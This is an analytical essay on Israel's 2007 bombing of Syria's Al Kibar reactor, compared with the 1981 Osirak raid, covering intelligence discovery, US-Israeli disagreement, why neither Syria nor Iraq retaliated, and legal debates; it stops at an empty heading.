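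The plutonium would have been spread thinly through the fuel. Yongbyon's core holds 48 tonnes of uranium, and in a core that size, a year's output of 6.75 kilograms of plutonium comes to about 140 grams per tonne. To collect enough for one bomb after a year, Syria would have had to dissolve tens of tonnes of intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding. That requires a reprocessing plant, and in 2007 neither Israel nor the United States could find one.

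### How Israel and the United States found the reactor

US intelligence had followed contacts between Syria and North Korea's nuclear organisations since 2001, and later concluded that these contacts had probably begun in 1997. By 2003 analysts judged that the work was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They then searched satellite images and found a large unexplained building near the river, already complete on the outside.

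Israel had less information to work from. Its military says it began to learn of foreign experts at the site in late 2004 (Heller, 2018, *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*). Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence at the time, later put Israel's knowledge of the nuclear project in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (Shoval and Limor, 2018) quotes him as saying that Mossad's first operations abroad found nothing. Many of his colleagues thought that looking for a Syrian programme was a waste of resources when Iran was the main worry.

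Accounts of the breakthrough in March 2007 differ. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA meeting. They copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. Ehud Olmert, the prime minister who ordered the strike, gives a different account in a book published in September 2026. In an extract, *הקצינה שחשפה את הכור בסוריה כמעט נזרקה מהמוסד* (Olmert, 2026), a female agent took a memory stick from a senior Syrian's hotel room. The find vindicated a Mossad officer whose superiors had told her she was wasting her time on a chicken coop.

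In a third account, by the writers Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal, agents broke into a laptop in a London hotel in July 2007. That cannot have been the original discovery, because Israel had shown its photographs to the Americans in April. In all three accounts, Israel got its proof from a Syrian official's files outside Syria. Olmert said Israel had also considered abducting the head of the Atomic Energy Commission to learn what the building was, according to Euronews' *من "حدس" ضابطة في الموساد إلى قصف منشأة الكبر* (2026).

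The files contained photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. The CIA had dozens of such pictures and checked whether they showed Al Kibar. Analysts matched windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. They also traced a ventilation duct from the reactor hall to the window where it came out. Another photograph showed Othman in Syria with the head of the North Korean plant that made Yongbyon's fuel.

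Hayden gave more detail in a speech that September, which Lewis reproduced in *Hayden on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). The analysts had tested whether the building could be a conventional power station or a water-treatment plant, and neither fitted the evidence. They also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use, to replace the one it had promised to shut down, but decided it was probably for Syria. Hayden thought the CIA would soon have identified the reactor even without the foreign photographs, because workers laid large cooling pipes to the river in spring 2007. This is easier to say in hindsight, and by that spring the reactor was within months of completion.

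Because the photographs came from a foreign intelligence service, some outsiders suspected they were forged. Later evidence makes that very unlikely. When Syria demolished the ruin, it exposed a concrete vessel and shielded rooms where the photographs had shown them. The IAEA bought its own radar image of the wreck, found particles of processed uranium in soil samples, and concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the agency's latest inspections confirmed it was a gas-cooled graphite reactor.

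North Korea's role was harder to prove. Lewis argued that the evidence for it was largely the reactor's likeness to the one at Yongbyon, which was itself copied from older designs, and that Syria might have managed with less help than the CIA supposed. But a second former director of the Syrian research centre said in August 2026 that North Korea had supplied "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance". This is one man's recollection, but he had little reason to play down Syria's role.

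### Why Bush refused to bomb it

Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, took the evidence to Washington in April 2007 and briefed Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser. Olmert wanted the United States to carry out the strike. In an interview summarised in Middle East Forum's *Ori Wertman on the Inside Story of Israel's Destruction of Syria's Nuclear*, he said an American attack would do more to deter Iran and would make Assad less likely to retaliate against Israel.

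US intelligence was sure that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons. It had found neither a reprocessing plant nor any sign that someone was designing a bomb. Hayden told Bush that he could not find the weapons team, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*.

The officials at the *Background Briefing* said they believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other reason to build it. They rated their confidence "low" because they had inferred this from the reactor itself, with no separate evidence, and not because they doubted the conclusion. In an account published by Ynetnews, Hayden has since recalled telling Bush directly that the reactor was "part of a weapons program". That statement is compatible with the low rating, but a president deciding whether to bomb a country could reasonably give more weight to the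 rating.

President George W. Bush had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that this history constrained him in 2007, because the intelligence agencies were unwilling to support another big military operation based mainly on their own judgements. CIA analysts also feared an all-out war with Syria.

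Bush's officials proposed exposing the reactor and combining diplomacy with the threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable it before it began operating. In late July, Bush told Olmert that he would take the matter to the UN Security Council. Olmert said he was "very disappointed" and that Israel would act alone. The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* quotes Elliott Abrams, then one of Bush's deputy advisers, who remembers Olmert answering more bluntly: "If you're not going to act against the reactor, then we are." US officials said afterwards that Israel had not asked for their approval and that they had not given it.

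The American and Israeli governments disagreed mainly about what the missing reprocessing plant meant. The Americans thought there was time for diplomacy, because Syria could not turn its reactor fuel into a bomb without such a plant. Israel wanted to act before the reactor started up, because it felt unable to bomb a running reactor. If it waited, Syria could build a reprocessing plant later, or might already have hidden one. Public diplomacy could even have left Israel less time, by giving Assad a reason to start the reactor quickly.

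The IAEA has since found that Syria intended one of the related sites for "planned reprocessing activities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This supports Israel's view of the reactor's purpose. But the agency has not said that Syria ever operated a reprocessing plant, so the finding doesn't show that the American analysts missed a finished one.

### How long did Israel have?

By early August 2007 the pipeline and pump house were complete on the outside. US officials saw nothing else that Syria had to build before starting the reactor, although they thought weeks or months of testing were likely. Israeli military intelligence estimated at one point that Israel had about two months to act. In 2018 Israel's military said the reactor had been due to start at the end of 2007, nearly four months after the strike.

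Israel again ruled out bombing a working reactor. Its concern at Osirak had been fallout over Baghdad. This time, according to the Hudson Institute, Israel argued that radioactive material would have entered the Euphrates and flowed downstream into Iraq. Shoval and Limor report that officials expected mass deaths and decades of pollution.

The prediction of mass deaths looks exaggerated. Al Kibar was in a thinly populated area, and its reactor had less than two-thirds of Osirak's power. Donnelly, the congressional researcher, had not expected lethal radiation exposures in Baghdad even if Osirak were bombed while running. But a graphite core can burn, and a fire could have carried radioactivity further than an explosion in a pool of water. Israel would have found it very hard to justify even a smaller release into a river that two countries depend on.

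### Why only the main building?

According to Al Majalla, Yadlin told the broadcaster Al Sharq on 26 August 2026 that Israel concentrated on the reactor's main building because any uranium Syria held would lose its value once the reactor was gone.

That reasoning is sound for the plutonium route. The fuel was natural uranium metal, which cannot explode and contains no plutonium until a reactor has irradiated it. The same argument would have been much weaker in 1981, because the French fuel that survived at Osirak was already bomb-grade. Even in 2007 the argument was incomplete, because natural uranium can also be enriched for a bomb. On Holdren's figures, about 6 tonnes would be enough for one. But Syria would have needed a centrifuge plant to enrich it, and is not known to have had one.

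Yadlin was also speaking with hindsight. Eight days earlier, Grossi had been in Damascus to discuss nuclear material newly found in Syria, and anyone defending the 2007 decision had to explain why Israel had not destroyed the uranium. Israel may not have known where it was. When reporters asked in April 2008 where Syria would have got its uranium, the US officials had nothing they could share. A general's recollection nineteen years later is not enough to establish that Israel knew of a fuel store and chose not to strike it.

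Fear of war with Syria was another reason to limit the strike to a small target. Israel's commanders assumed that Assad would respond by firing missiles at Israeli cities. They stepped up training and bought equipment, on the pretext of correcting failings from the 2006 war in Lebanon. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, said he worried most that the real reason would leak before the army was ready. Striking more targets would have put more aircraft over Syria, probably killed more Syrians, and been harder for Assad to ignore.

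Israel therefore left much of the project standing. When IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, the electrical equipment and all the pumps at the river and on the site were working. Syria had by then connected the pumps to a water-treatment plant about 5 kilometres away and claimed that this had always been their purpose. It also told the inspectors that it had recovered some working equipment from the bombed building. Israel had bombed none of the three other locations that the IAEA had been told were connected with the reactor.

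The attack brought down the reactor's central hall and the light walls and roof around it. The White House described the damage as beyond repair.

### The night of 5–6 September 2007

Israel admitted the raid on 21 March 2018 and released some details. According to Heller, eight F-15 fighters left two bases in southern Israel at 10.30 p.m. on 5 September and returned four hours later. Other accounts of the disclosure also include F-16s. The target was 450 kilometres north-east of Damascus, and the aircraft reached it shortly after midnight. Heller gives the operation's name as Outside the Box, while Shoval and Limor call it Operation Arizona. The foreign press had long known it as Operation Orchard.

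Much of what people repeat about that night comes from press reports, many of them based on anonymous sources. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported that Israel also attacked a Syrian radar site near the Turkish border, using precision bombs and jamming. Of the press reports, this one matters most for judging how narrow the raid was. Another magazine, IEEE Spectrum, passed on a claim from European sources that Israel had disabled the air defences through a secret switch built into them.

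| Claim about the raid | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Eight aircraft flew from southern Israel and back in four hours | Israel's military, 2018 |
| The reactor had no fuel in it when the bombs fell | US officials, 2008 |
| Israel bombed and jammed a radar site near the Turkish border | Aviation Week |
| Israel fed false images to Syria's radar operators | Press reports |
| A hidden switch turned off the air defences | IEEE Spectrum, citing European sources |
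| Commandos marked the building with lasers for the bombers | Press reports |
| Commandos had collected soil at the site in August | Press reports |
| About ten North Koreans died | Press reports |

Heller's account of what Israel disclosed does not include the radar attack, the electronic deception or the commandos, and neither does Shoval and Limor's. Some form of jamming is plausible, because the aircraft crossed a defended country and all returned. The story of the switch is weaker, because it depends on unnamed people describing a secret that few could have known.

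If Aviation Week was right about the radar, Israel hit a Syrian military position as well as the reactor. The attack on the radar would still have served only to get the bombers in and out. Israel did not go on to attack the rest of Syria's air defences, its missiles or its government. Assad did not treat the bombing of a military post as a separate provocation, though he could have.

The pre-mission briefing, which Israel also released in 2018, said that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Military censorship enforced this policy within Israel for more than a decade. Olmert used to say only that Israel was involved "according to foreign sources". After Bush described the strike in his 2010 memoirs, Olmert said he did not want to deny it and could not.

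The military would not explain why it finally spoke. Heller suggests that Olmert was about to publish his own memoir, or that Israel wanted to warn Iran, whose forces were by then established in Syria. The second explanation fits what officials said that day. Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff, linked the strike to the one in 1981 and called both a message to Israel's future enemies. Eisenkot, who had commanded Israel's northern front in 2007, described the raid as Israel's most comprehensive attack in Syria since the 1973 war. He said everyone involved had known that it could start another war.

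## Did hitting only one building keep Iraq and Syria from hitting back?

Syria may have held back partly because Israel destroyed one building and left almost everything else alone, so Syria could see that Israel's aims were limited and that it had no need to hit back. The war with Iran better explains why Iraq did not retaliate.

### What a victim can infer from a narrow target

A government under attack does not know the attacker's plans, so it has to use what the bombs hit to guess what will come next. If it expects a wider war, it has reason to use its missiles and aircraft before it loses them, but it can wait if it thinks the attack is over.

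An attacker planning a war would normally use surprise to hit the enemy's forces. In June 1967 Israel opened its war with Egypt by destroying the Egyptian air force on the ground. Bombing a reactor but leaving the airfields and missile launchers intact alerts the enemy without weakening its forces, so the victim can reasonably conclude that the attacker only wanted to destroy the reactor.

The victim of a strike on one building should be more confident that the attacker's aims are limited if an attacker with wider aims would rarely start that way. Suppose, for illustration, that Assad thought limited and wider aims equally likely before the raid, and that an attacker with limited aims would always hit just one building. If an attacker with wider aims would start that way one time in ten, the probability of limited aims rises to 91 per cent after the raid (1 ÷ 1.1). If it would do so half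 the time, the probability rises only to 67 per cent (1 ÷ 1.5).

An attacker with wider aims might well hit only one building at first, either to see how the victim responds or because it lacks the means to do more. The aircraft that bombed Osirak flew close to the limit of their range, and Israel would have struggled to keep up a bombing campaign around Baghdad. An attacker might also not know about other targets. Israel did not strike Syria's fuel plant, its fuel store, or the other fuel-cycle sites that Al Majalla described in 2026. Assad could have taken this as restraint, but he could equally have concluded that Israel had not found these sites yet and would come back when it did.

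A government that is sure the attack is over may still retaliate to discourage another raid or avoid looking weak. The attacker's restraint doesn't remove those motives. It may even make retaliation look safer, since an attacker that tried hard to avoid a war will probably tolerate a single small reprisal.

Israel's restraint was also conditional. After the 1981 raid, Begin said the reactor was gone and "there won't be any others in the future", in a speech quoted in Military Strategy Magazine's *The No Comment Policy*. Iraq could infer that Israel had finished for the moment but would attack again if Iraq rebuilt.

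### Why Saddam did not strike back

Iraq had been at war with Iran for more than eight months when Israel bombed Osirak. Its invasion had stalled, and the eastern front occupied most of its army and air force. Saddam could see that a second war, against the region's strongest air force, would be reckless, even if he knew nothing about Israel's aims.

He had also just lost aircraft in western Iraq. On 4 April 1981, nine weeks before the Israeli raid, Iranian Phantoms attacked H-3, a group of airfields near the Jordanian border where Iraq kept aircraft out of Iran's reach. Iran claimed to have destroyed 48 of them, which nobody outside Iraq could confirm. These airfields were among the Iraqi bases closest to Israel, so the Iranian attack probably reduced Iraq's options for a reprisal. It cannot have removed them all, because Iraq kept flying combat missions against Iran and would have needed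 only a few bombers for a symbolic strike.

Distance made even token retaliation difficult for Iraq. Baghdad is about 900 kilometres from Tel Aviv, and Iraq's Scud missiles had a range of about 300 kilometres, too short to reach Israel's main cities from Iraqi soil. Iraqi bombers could fly that far, but they would have had to cross Jordan, Saudi Arabia or Syria, whose government supported Iran. They would also have lacked the surprise that Israel had when it flew the other way, because the Israeli air force would have been expecting an attack.

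Diplomacy is better seen as a consolation for Iraq than as the reason it didn't hit back. Iraq complained to the Security Council, and within twelve days the Council's members, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Israeli strike. This was safer for Saddam than an air raid on Tel Aviv, which would have lost Iraq that sympathy. But Iraq would surely have gone to the Council even if it had been able to strike back.

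The war with Iran is the strongest of these explanations and could have been enough by itself. The narrow target may still have made it easier for Saddam not to retaliate. Israel had left Iraq's army, oil industry and government alone, and he could survive the loss of a reactor that had never run. If Israel had bombed his oil terminals or his palace, he might have felt he had to respond, whatever the state of his air force.

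### What the 1981 raid cost Israel

The raid had diplomatic consequences for Israel. On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned Israel and called on it to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to civilian nuclear technology and declared Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" (Chachko, 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*). The Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq's foreign minister attributed this to American protection. Israel never compensated Iraq and has not opened its reactor at Dimona to the IAEA.

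The United States had supplied the F-16s that bombed Osirak. After the raid, President Ronald Reagan's government held back four more that were due for delivery in June. It extended the suspension because Israel bombed Beirut in July, then lifted it on 17 August, about ten weeks after the raid.

The IAEA's penalties lasted longer but also hurt the agency. In September 1981 its General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later a narrow majority rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away from the agency's work until 1983, after it received assurances that Israel was still a full member.

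The legal dispute was about anticipatory self-defence, the use of force before an enemy has attacked. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept defence against an imminent attack, relying on a formula that the American statesman Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Under that formula, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

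Israel told the Council that it had acted within Article 51. As Chachko reads its letter, Israel considered the strike necessary because the reactor would soon be running, and proportionate because Israel had hit one target and tried to limit casualties. Hitting only one target was therefore also part of Israel's legal defence. But proportionality only limits how a state may defend itself. Israel first had to show that it had a right to use force, and no Iraqi attack was imminent.

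Some people still defend Israel's argument that waiting until an attack is imminent means waiting too long. Critics answer that relaxing the imminence rule would let any government attack another on a guess about its intentions. Chachko describes the critics' view as dominant among international lawyers.

Israel has never given a legal justification for the 2007 strike. This matters because customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows it. Some lawyers took Israel's silence as a sign that it doubted its legal case. Chachko disagrees because the Israeli leaders who spoke in 2018 said they had kept quiet to avoid a war. She also suggests that the weak international reaction may mean that governments are becoming more open to such strikes in extreme cases, such as a secret military reactor in a hostile neighbouring state.

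Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) replies, more persuasively, that Israel has never claimed a legal right to carry out the strike, so others cannot treat the strike as support for one. Governments had plenty of reasons to say nothing in 2007, since Syria had broken its treaty obligations and nobody asked the Security Council to vote. Israel may have valued silence too. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* lists avoiding legal complaints and protecting Israel's discreet cooperation with Turkey and Jordan among the benefits.

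### Were the 1991 Scuds a delayed reply?

Iraq eventually attacked Israel. On 18 January 1991, a day after an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Tel Aviv and Haifa. Iraqi engineers had roughly doubled the missile's range since 1981. Iraq had fired about forty at Israel by the time the war ended in late February. That month it announced that it had fired at Dimona, the Israeli reactor site that was the obvious counterpart to Osirak.

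The timing makes revenge an unlikely main motive. Iraq had used its longer-range missiles against Tehran in early 1988, and its war with Iran ended that August. For more than two years afterward, it could have hit Israel without fighting another war at the same time, but it did not. It attacked only when drawing Israel into the Gulf War might have led Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia to leave the coalition. Israel understood this and, under American pressure, did not retaliate.

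The missile attacks are still useful evidence about 1981. They show that Saddam was willing to bombard Israeli cities once he had the means and was already under attack by a stronger enemy. That fits the view that weakness and the war with Iran had restrained him ten years earlier, and gives little support to the idea that Israel's choice of target had reassured him. In April 1990 he threatened to burn half of Israel if it tried to do anything against Iraq, apparently to deter another raid like the one on Osirak.

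### The days after the raid on Al Kibar

Syria was much better placed to hit back. It bordered Israel, was not at war with anyone else, and had missiles that could carry chemical warheads to any part of Israel. Relations were already tense, and *Cable* (2007), a report from the US embassy in Tel Aviv published by WikiLeaks, describes both countries as being on high alert.

Israel's planners considered a wide air attack, a narrow one and a ground raid by special forces. According to Makovsky, they chose the narrow air attack mainly because they thought Assad was less likely to retaliate if the attack attracted little attention. Psychologists who had studied him for the army argued that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018), in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*,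 call the idea a conceptual innovation in Israeli intelligence.

In 2007, hitting only one building therefore had a second purpose besides showing that Israel's aims were limited. It gave Syria deniability, because a single ruined building in a desert canyon is easy to hide or explain away.

Israeli ministers were not sure that hitting only the reactor would keep Syria from retaliating. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, wanted to delay the strike so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. He and Olmert amended the cabinet's resolution by hand to record the possibility of war. They followed the raid from an underground room that would have served as Olmert's bunker in a war.

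All sides made evasive public statements afterward. Salon's *How Israel destroyed Syria's Al Kibar nuclear reactor* (2009), first published in the German magazine Der Spiegel, gives the times of the earliest ones.

| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2007, 2.55 p.m. | Syria's state news agency | Air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, which dropped munitions in deserted areas and did no damage |
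| 6 September, 6.46 p.m. | Israeli military spokesman | "This incident never occurred" |
| 6 September, 8.46 p.m. | US State Department | It had only second-hand reports, which contradicted each other |
| 1 October | Assad, to the BBC | Israel had hit an unused military building; Syria might respond, but not necessarily "bomb for bomb" |
| 2 October | Israel's military censor | Israeli aircraft had attacked a target deep inside Syria |
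| January 2009 | Assad, to Der Spiegel | The site had been "nothing but a conventional military base" |

Syria's ambassador to the UN, Bashar Ja'afari, contradicted President Assad by insisting that Israel had bombed nothing. But Syria never hid the intrusion. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a collection of US embassy cables, includes an editorial in which the government newspaper Tishreen complained of "Israeli aggression" and asked why Washington would not comment. Assad concealed what Israel had hit and how much damage it had done, which let him accuse Israel of violating Syrian airspace, a much smaller offence, without having to avenge the loss of a reactor.

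Israel seems to have waited for Assad to settle on a story. Military Strategy Magazine points out that the censor did not release the first Israeli admission until the day after Assad's BBC interview. By then he had committed himself to saying that he had lost nothing important.

Few Syrians were in a position to demand revenge. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst then living in Damascus, told Makovsky that people there didn't believe Assad had built a reactor or that Israel had destroyed one. Even Syria's chief of staff had not known about the project. When he heard about the strike, he thought Israel had bombed the wrong address, according to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*.

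### The message through Erdoğan

According to Salon, Olmert telephoned Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Turkish prime minister, immediately after the raid and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant, but planned no further hostile action and still wanted peace. Olmert also offered not to draw attention to the strike if Assad did not.

This is the clearest evidence that Israel did not expect its choice of target to reassure Syria enough by itself, but it is uncertain because the account relies heavily on anonymous sources. Makovsky does not mention a telephone call. He writes that Olmert briefed Erdoğan on the attack and the reasons for it in London on 23 October, almost seven weeks after the strike. Oneindia's *Olmert says apologised to Turkey over Syria strike* (2007) confirms that they met in London that month. Olmert apologised there because Israeli aircraft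 had apparently dropped fuel tanks on Turkish territory, which had led Turkey to protest.

Both accounts could be true, since Olmert might have called in September and explained himself more fully in October. But if the first message went out in late October, it came too late to influence Assad when he was most likely to strike back.

According to Ynet, Israel promised to refrain from further military action "in the immediate future" and not to act unless provoked. Because this assurance covered only the immediate future, it was much weaker than a statement that Israel planned nothing more. If Assad received that version, he still had to consider whether Israel was only pausing.

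In March 2008 Olmert told visiting American congressmen that Syria's mobile missiles had been on full alert after the strike and that Assad had decided not to fire. "That took discipline," he said, according to a leaked cable that Ynet summarised. We have only Olmert's word for this, and he had an interest in presenting the raid as a well-judged risk. If the account is true, the alert suggests that the narrow target had not fully reassured Assad. It does not show that he came close to attacking, because a government also puts its missiles on alert when it expects more bombing.

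Other governments made it easy for Assad to do nothing. Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment. Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. Few states condemned the strike, and Chachko notes that most of the Arab world stayed silent. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice insisted on honouring Israel's request for silence. In Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear* (2018), an American who took part in the deliberations recalls the reasoning that if everyone kept quiet, Assad might do nothing, and that each passing day made him less likely to admit the attack and respond.

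### Dagan's forecast and the CIA's

Before the raid, Mossad and the CIA disagreed about how Assad would react. Mossad's Meir Dagan urged the CIA's Michael Hayden to persuade Bush to destroy the reactor with B-2 stealth bombers, but Hayden's analysts thought Assad would answer an American raid with all-out war. Arms Control Wonk (2011) explains that US intelligence officials' slogan, "no core, no war", meant they wanted to keep the reactor from operating without causing a wider conflict.

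Both sides agreed that Assad was weak. He had withdrawn his army from Lebanon in 2005 under heavy international pressure after the murder of former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri. The CIA's analysts concluded that he could not withstand another embarrassment and would have to prove his strength. Dagan thought Assad would avoid a direct fight with Israel, as he always had. Retaliation would also reveal a reactor he had hidden even from his Russian allies. Dagan predicted that Assad would do nothing if Israel attacked covertly and did not embarrass him.

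Hayden has since said that "Meir was right" and that his own analysts were wrong. He may be too generous to Dagan. The analysts were worried about an open American attack, and they preferred to publish the photographs and give Syria an ultimatum. Dagan's prediction depended on nobody publicizing the attack. Only the unpublicized attack took place, so the outcome confirmed his prediction but doesn't show whether the analysts were wrong about an open one.

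Assad's earlier behaviour suggests that the CIA was too pessimistic. Salon describes Israeli air strikes in 2003 and a flight of Israeli jets low over his residence in Damascus. None of these led to war, even though the flight was humiliating and hard to deny. Assad also kept his army out of the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006.

Assad may have held back because he expected to lose. Amos Yadlin told US intelligence officials in 2007 that Assad's government would be unlikely to survive a war with Israel, according to leaked documents reported by UPI (2011). If Assad thought the same, fear of defeat alone could explain his restraint. But Israel's choice of target could still have mattered. A ruler who expects to lose a war has good reason to avoid one only as long as he believes the enemy is not already starting it, and a narrow target could support that belief.

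### Why enemies keep each other's secrets

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson examines why a government would help an enemy hide a military operation. Goddard (2020) introduces a scholarly discussion of the book in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*. One of the book's main examples is the Korean War, in which the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight in the air and operate anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon detected them. The American government kept the secret for about half a century, according to a review of the book in Lawfare.

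Carson argues that both governments kept the secret because they feared a larger war. If the public had known that Soviet and American pilots were killing each other, the hawks in Washington would have gained strength and demanded retaliation. A government that hides its own actions or its enemy's also gives some evidence that it does not want to escalate, so secrecy let each side see that the other wanted to keep the war limited. Carson examined sixteen interventions, and the political scientist John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, judged that the theory correctly explains twelve of them.

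Much of this fits Al Kibar. Syrians who did not know about the reactor could not press Assad to avenge it. Olmert was unpopular after the 2006 Lebanon war, and claiming the strike publicly would have helped him. Because he gave that up, Israel's silence was a more convincing sign of limited aims than its choice of target. A government planning a longer campaign might also begin with one building, but it would have less reason to protect its enemy's reputation.

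Carson's theory covers wars and crises that are already under way, but Israel and Syria, though formally at war since 1948, were not fighting in September 2007. Schuessler also argues that states fight in secret when they can tolerate losing, but Israel did not think it could tolerate failing to destroy the reactor.

Dan Reiter notes in the same discussion that a secret operation has to be small, so it is an option only when a small force can do the job. At Al Kibar, eight aircraft could destroy the reactor in one night, so Israel could pursue an aim it considered vital without an open campaign. Having only one building to hit may have mattered most because it made deniability possible, and deniability probably did more than the signal of limited aims to keep Assad from responding.

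According to Military Strategy Magazine, such silence works best when the victim wants to avoid all-out war, both governments can control what their press reports, and the victim has its own reason to hide the attack. Syria met all three conditions in 2007, but Iraq did not in 1981, because it had declared Osirak to the IAEA and had nothing to gain by pretending the reactor did not exist. The bombs had also fallen near Baghdad, at a site where foreigners worked. Begin could perhaps have kept quiet and let suspicion fall on Iran, but neither government could have hidden the destruction.

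The silence about Al Kibar did not last. Soon after the raid, Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on Israeli television that he had been briefed on it, according to Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*. In April 2008 the CIA decided the danger of war had passed and showed Congress and reporters a video about the reactor and its destruction. That August snipers killed General Suleiman, who had run the project, at his seaside house in Tartus. Makovsky attributes the killing to Mossad and Israeli naval commandos. Syria did not retaliate for any of this. When Israel admitted the raid in 2018, Damascus again said nothing, as the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence* (2018) reported at the time.

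Carson would say of these disclosures that an open secret still helps to prevent escalation, because what a government officially admits matters even after everyone knows the truth. It is also possible that Assad never wanted a fight and would have stayed out of one even if Israel had announced the raid the next morning. Syria's indirect peace talks with Israel, held through Turkey in 2008, give some support to this. The talks ended that December over Israel's war in Gaza, and Israeli officials told Makovsky that the two sides never discussed Al Kibar.

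### Loud in 1981, quiet in 2007

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Israel hit a narrow target? | Yes | Yes, apart from a reported attack on a radar site |
| Did Israel keep quiet? | No, it announced the raid the next day | Yes, until 2018 |
| Did Israel send a private reassurance? | None known | Reportedly, through Erdoğan |
| Did the victim have a secret to protect? | No, the reactor was declared | Yes |
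| Was the victim fighting another war? | Yes, with Iran | No |
| Could the victim reach Israeli cities? | Only by air, with difficulty | Yes, with missiles |
| Did it retaliate with force? | No | No |

Iraq held back even though Israel had boasted about the raid, so secrecy is not always necessary to prevent retaliation. Saddam was already fighting a war and had few ways of reaching Israel, and those constraints could have prevented retaliation in 1981 as deniability did in 2007. Assad had neither constraint, so secrecy may have been necessary in Syria's case. Osirak therefore doesn't show that an attacker can safely announce a raid on a country that isn't already at war.

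The effect of hitting only one building is harder to judge, because both strikes did so and neither Iraq nor Syria hit back. The narrow target may have encouraged restraint, but the outcome would have been the same if the target's size had made no difference. Telling these apart would require knowing what Saddam or Assad would have done after a wider attack. Israel later struck arms convoys and military sites in Sudan, Lebanon and Syria without claiming responsibility, and Military Strategy Magazine finds that Israel's enemies rarely retaliated. These raids help only a little, because most were both narrow and unacknowledged, so they cannot show which of the two mattered. The magazine also warns that a state will absorb only so many attacks before it responds.

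The raids that took place also make narrow attacks look safer than they are, because leaders are most likely to call off the most dangerous strikes. Olmert's cabinet went ahead after hearing that Assad would probably not retaliate, while Indira Gandhi cancelled the riskier attack on Kahuta in Pakistan.

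## Did the 1981 strike slow Iraq's bomb or speed it up?

The strike probably did some of both. It ended Iraq's hope of getting plutonium from a French reactor, which would have been a slow and closely watched source. It also persuaded Saddam to pay for a secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq ran that effort badly and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. How much the raid contributed to this depends on how much plutonium Iraq could have got from Osirak if Israel had not bombed it.

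### What Iraq was doing before June 1981

Saddam's public remark in 1975 and his reported order in 1979 suggest that he wanted a nuclear weapon well before the raid. But a weapons programme also needs a leader, a budget, a chosen way of making fissile material and people working on the bomb itself. In June 1981 Iraq had an unfinished reactor and some Italian laboratories, and its best nuclear physicist was under arrest.

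Khidhir Hamza, the scientist whose reliability former colleagues dispute, said in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003) that he and his colleagues at first expected a weapon to take 20 or 30 years and the project to bring in money for Iraqi science in the meantime. Imad Khadduri, another of the scientists, says in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program* that from 1974 Iraq was "just testing the waters". Jafar Dhia Jafar's memoir, the subject of Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005), dates the start of Iraq's quest for weapons to the raid.

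Jafar and Khadduri had an obvious motive to present the bomb as a response to Israel, and other evidence makes Iraq's nuclear work before 1981 look less peaceful. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraqi scientists had studied enrichment and started a rudimentary laser project in the 1970s. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Iraq had also planned a 20 to 40 megawatt reactor using natural uranium and heavy water, and had bought a few minor items for it.

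*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses new Iraqi sources to conclude that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack. Her policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor outside safeguards, and did not intend to make plutonium for a bomb there. This account fits both the scientists' memories and the plans for a heavy-water reactor. Iraq was building an option to make a bomb later, but had not yet organised an attempt.

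### Jafar's return

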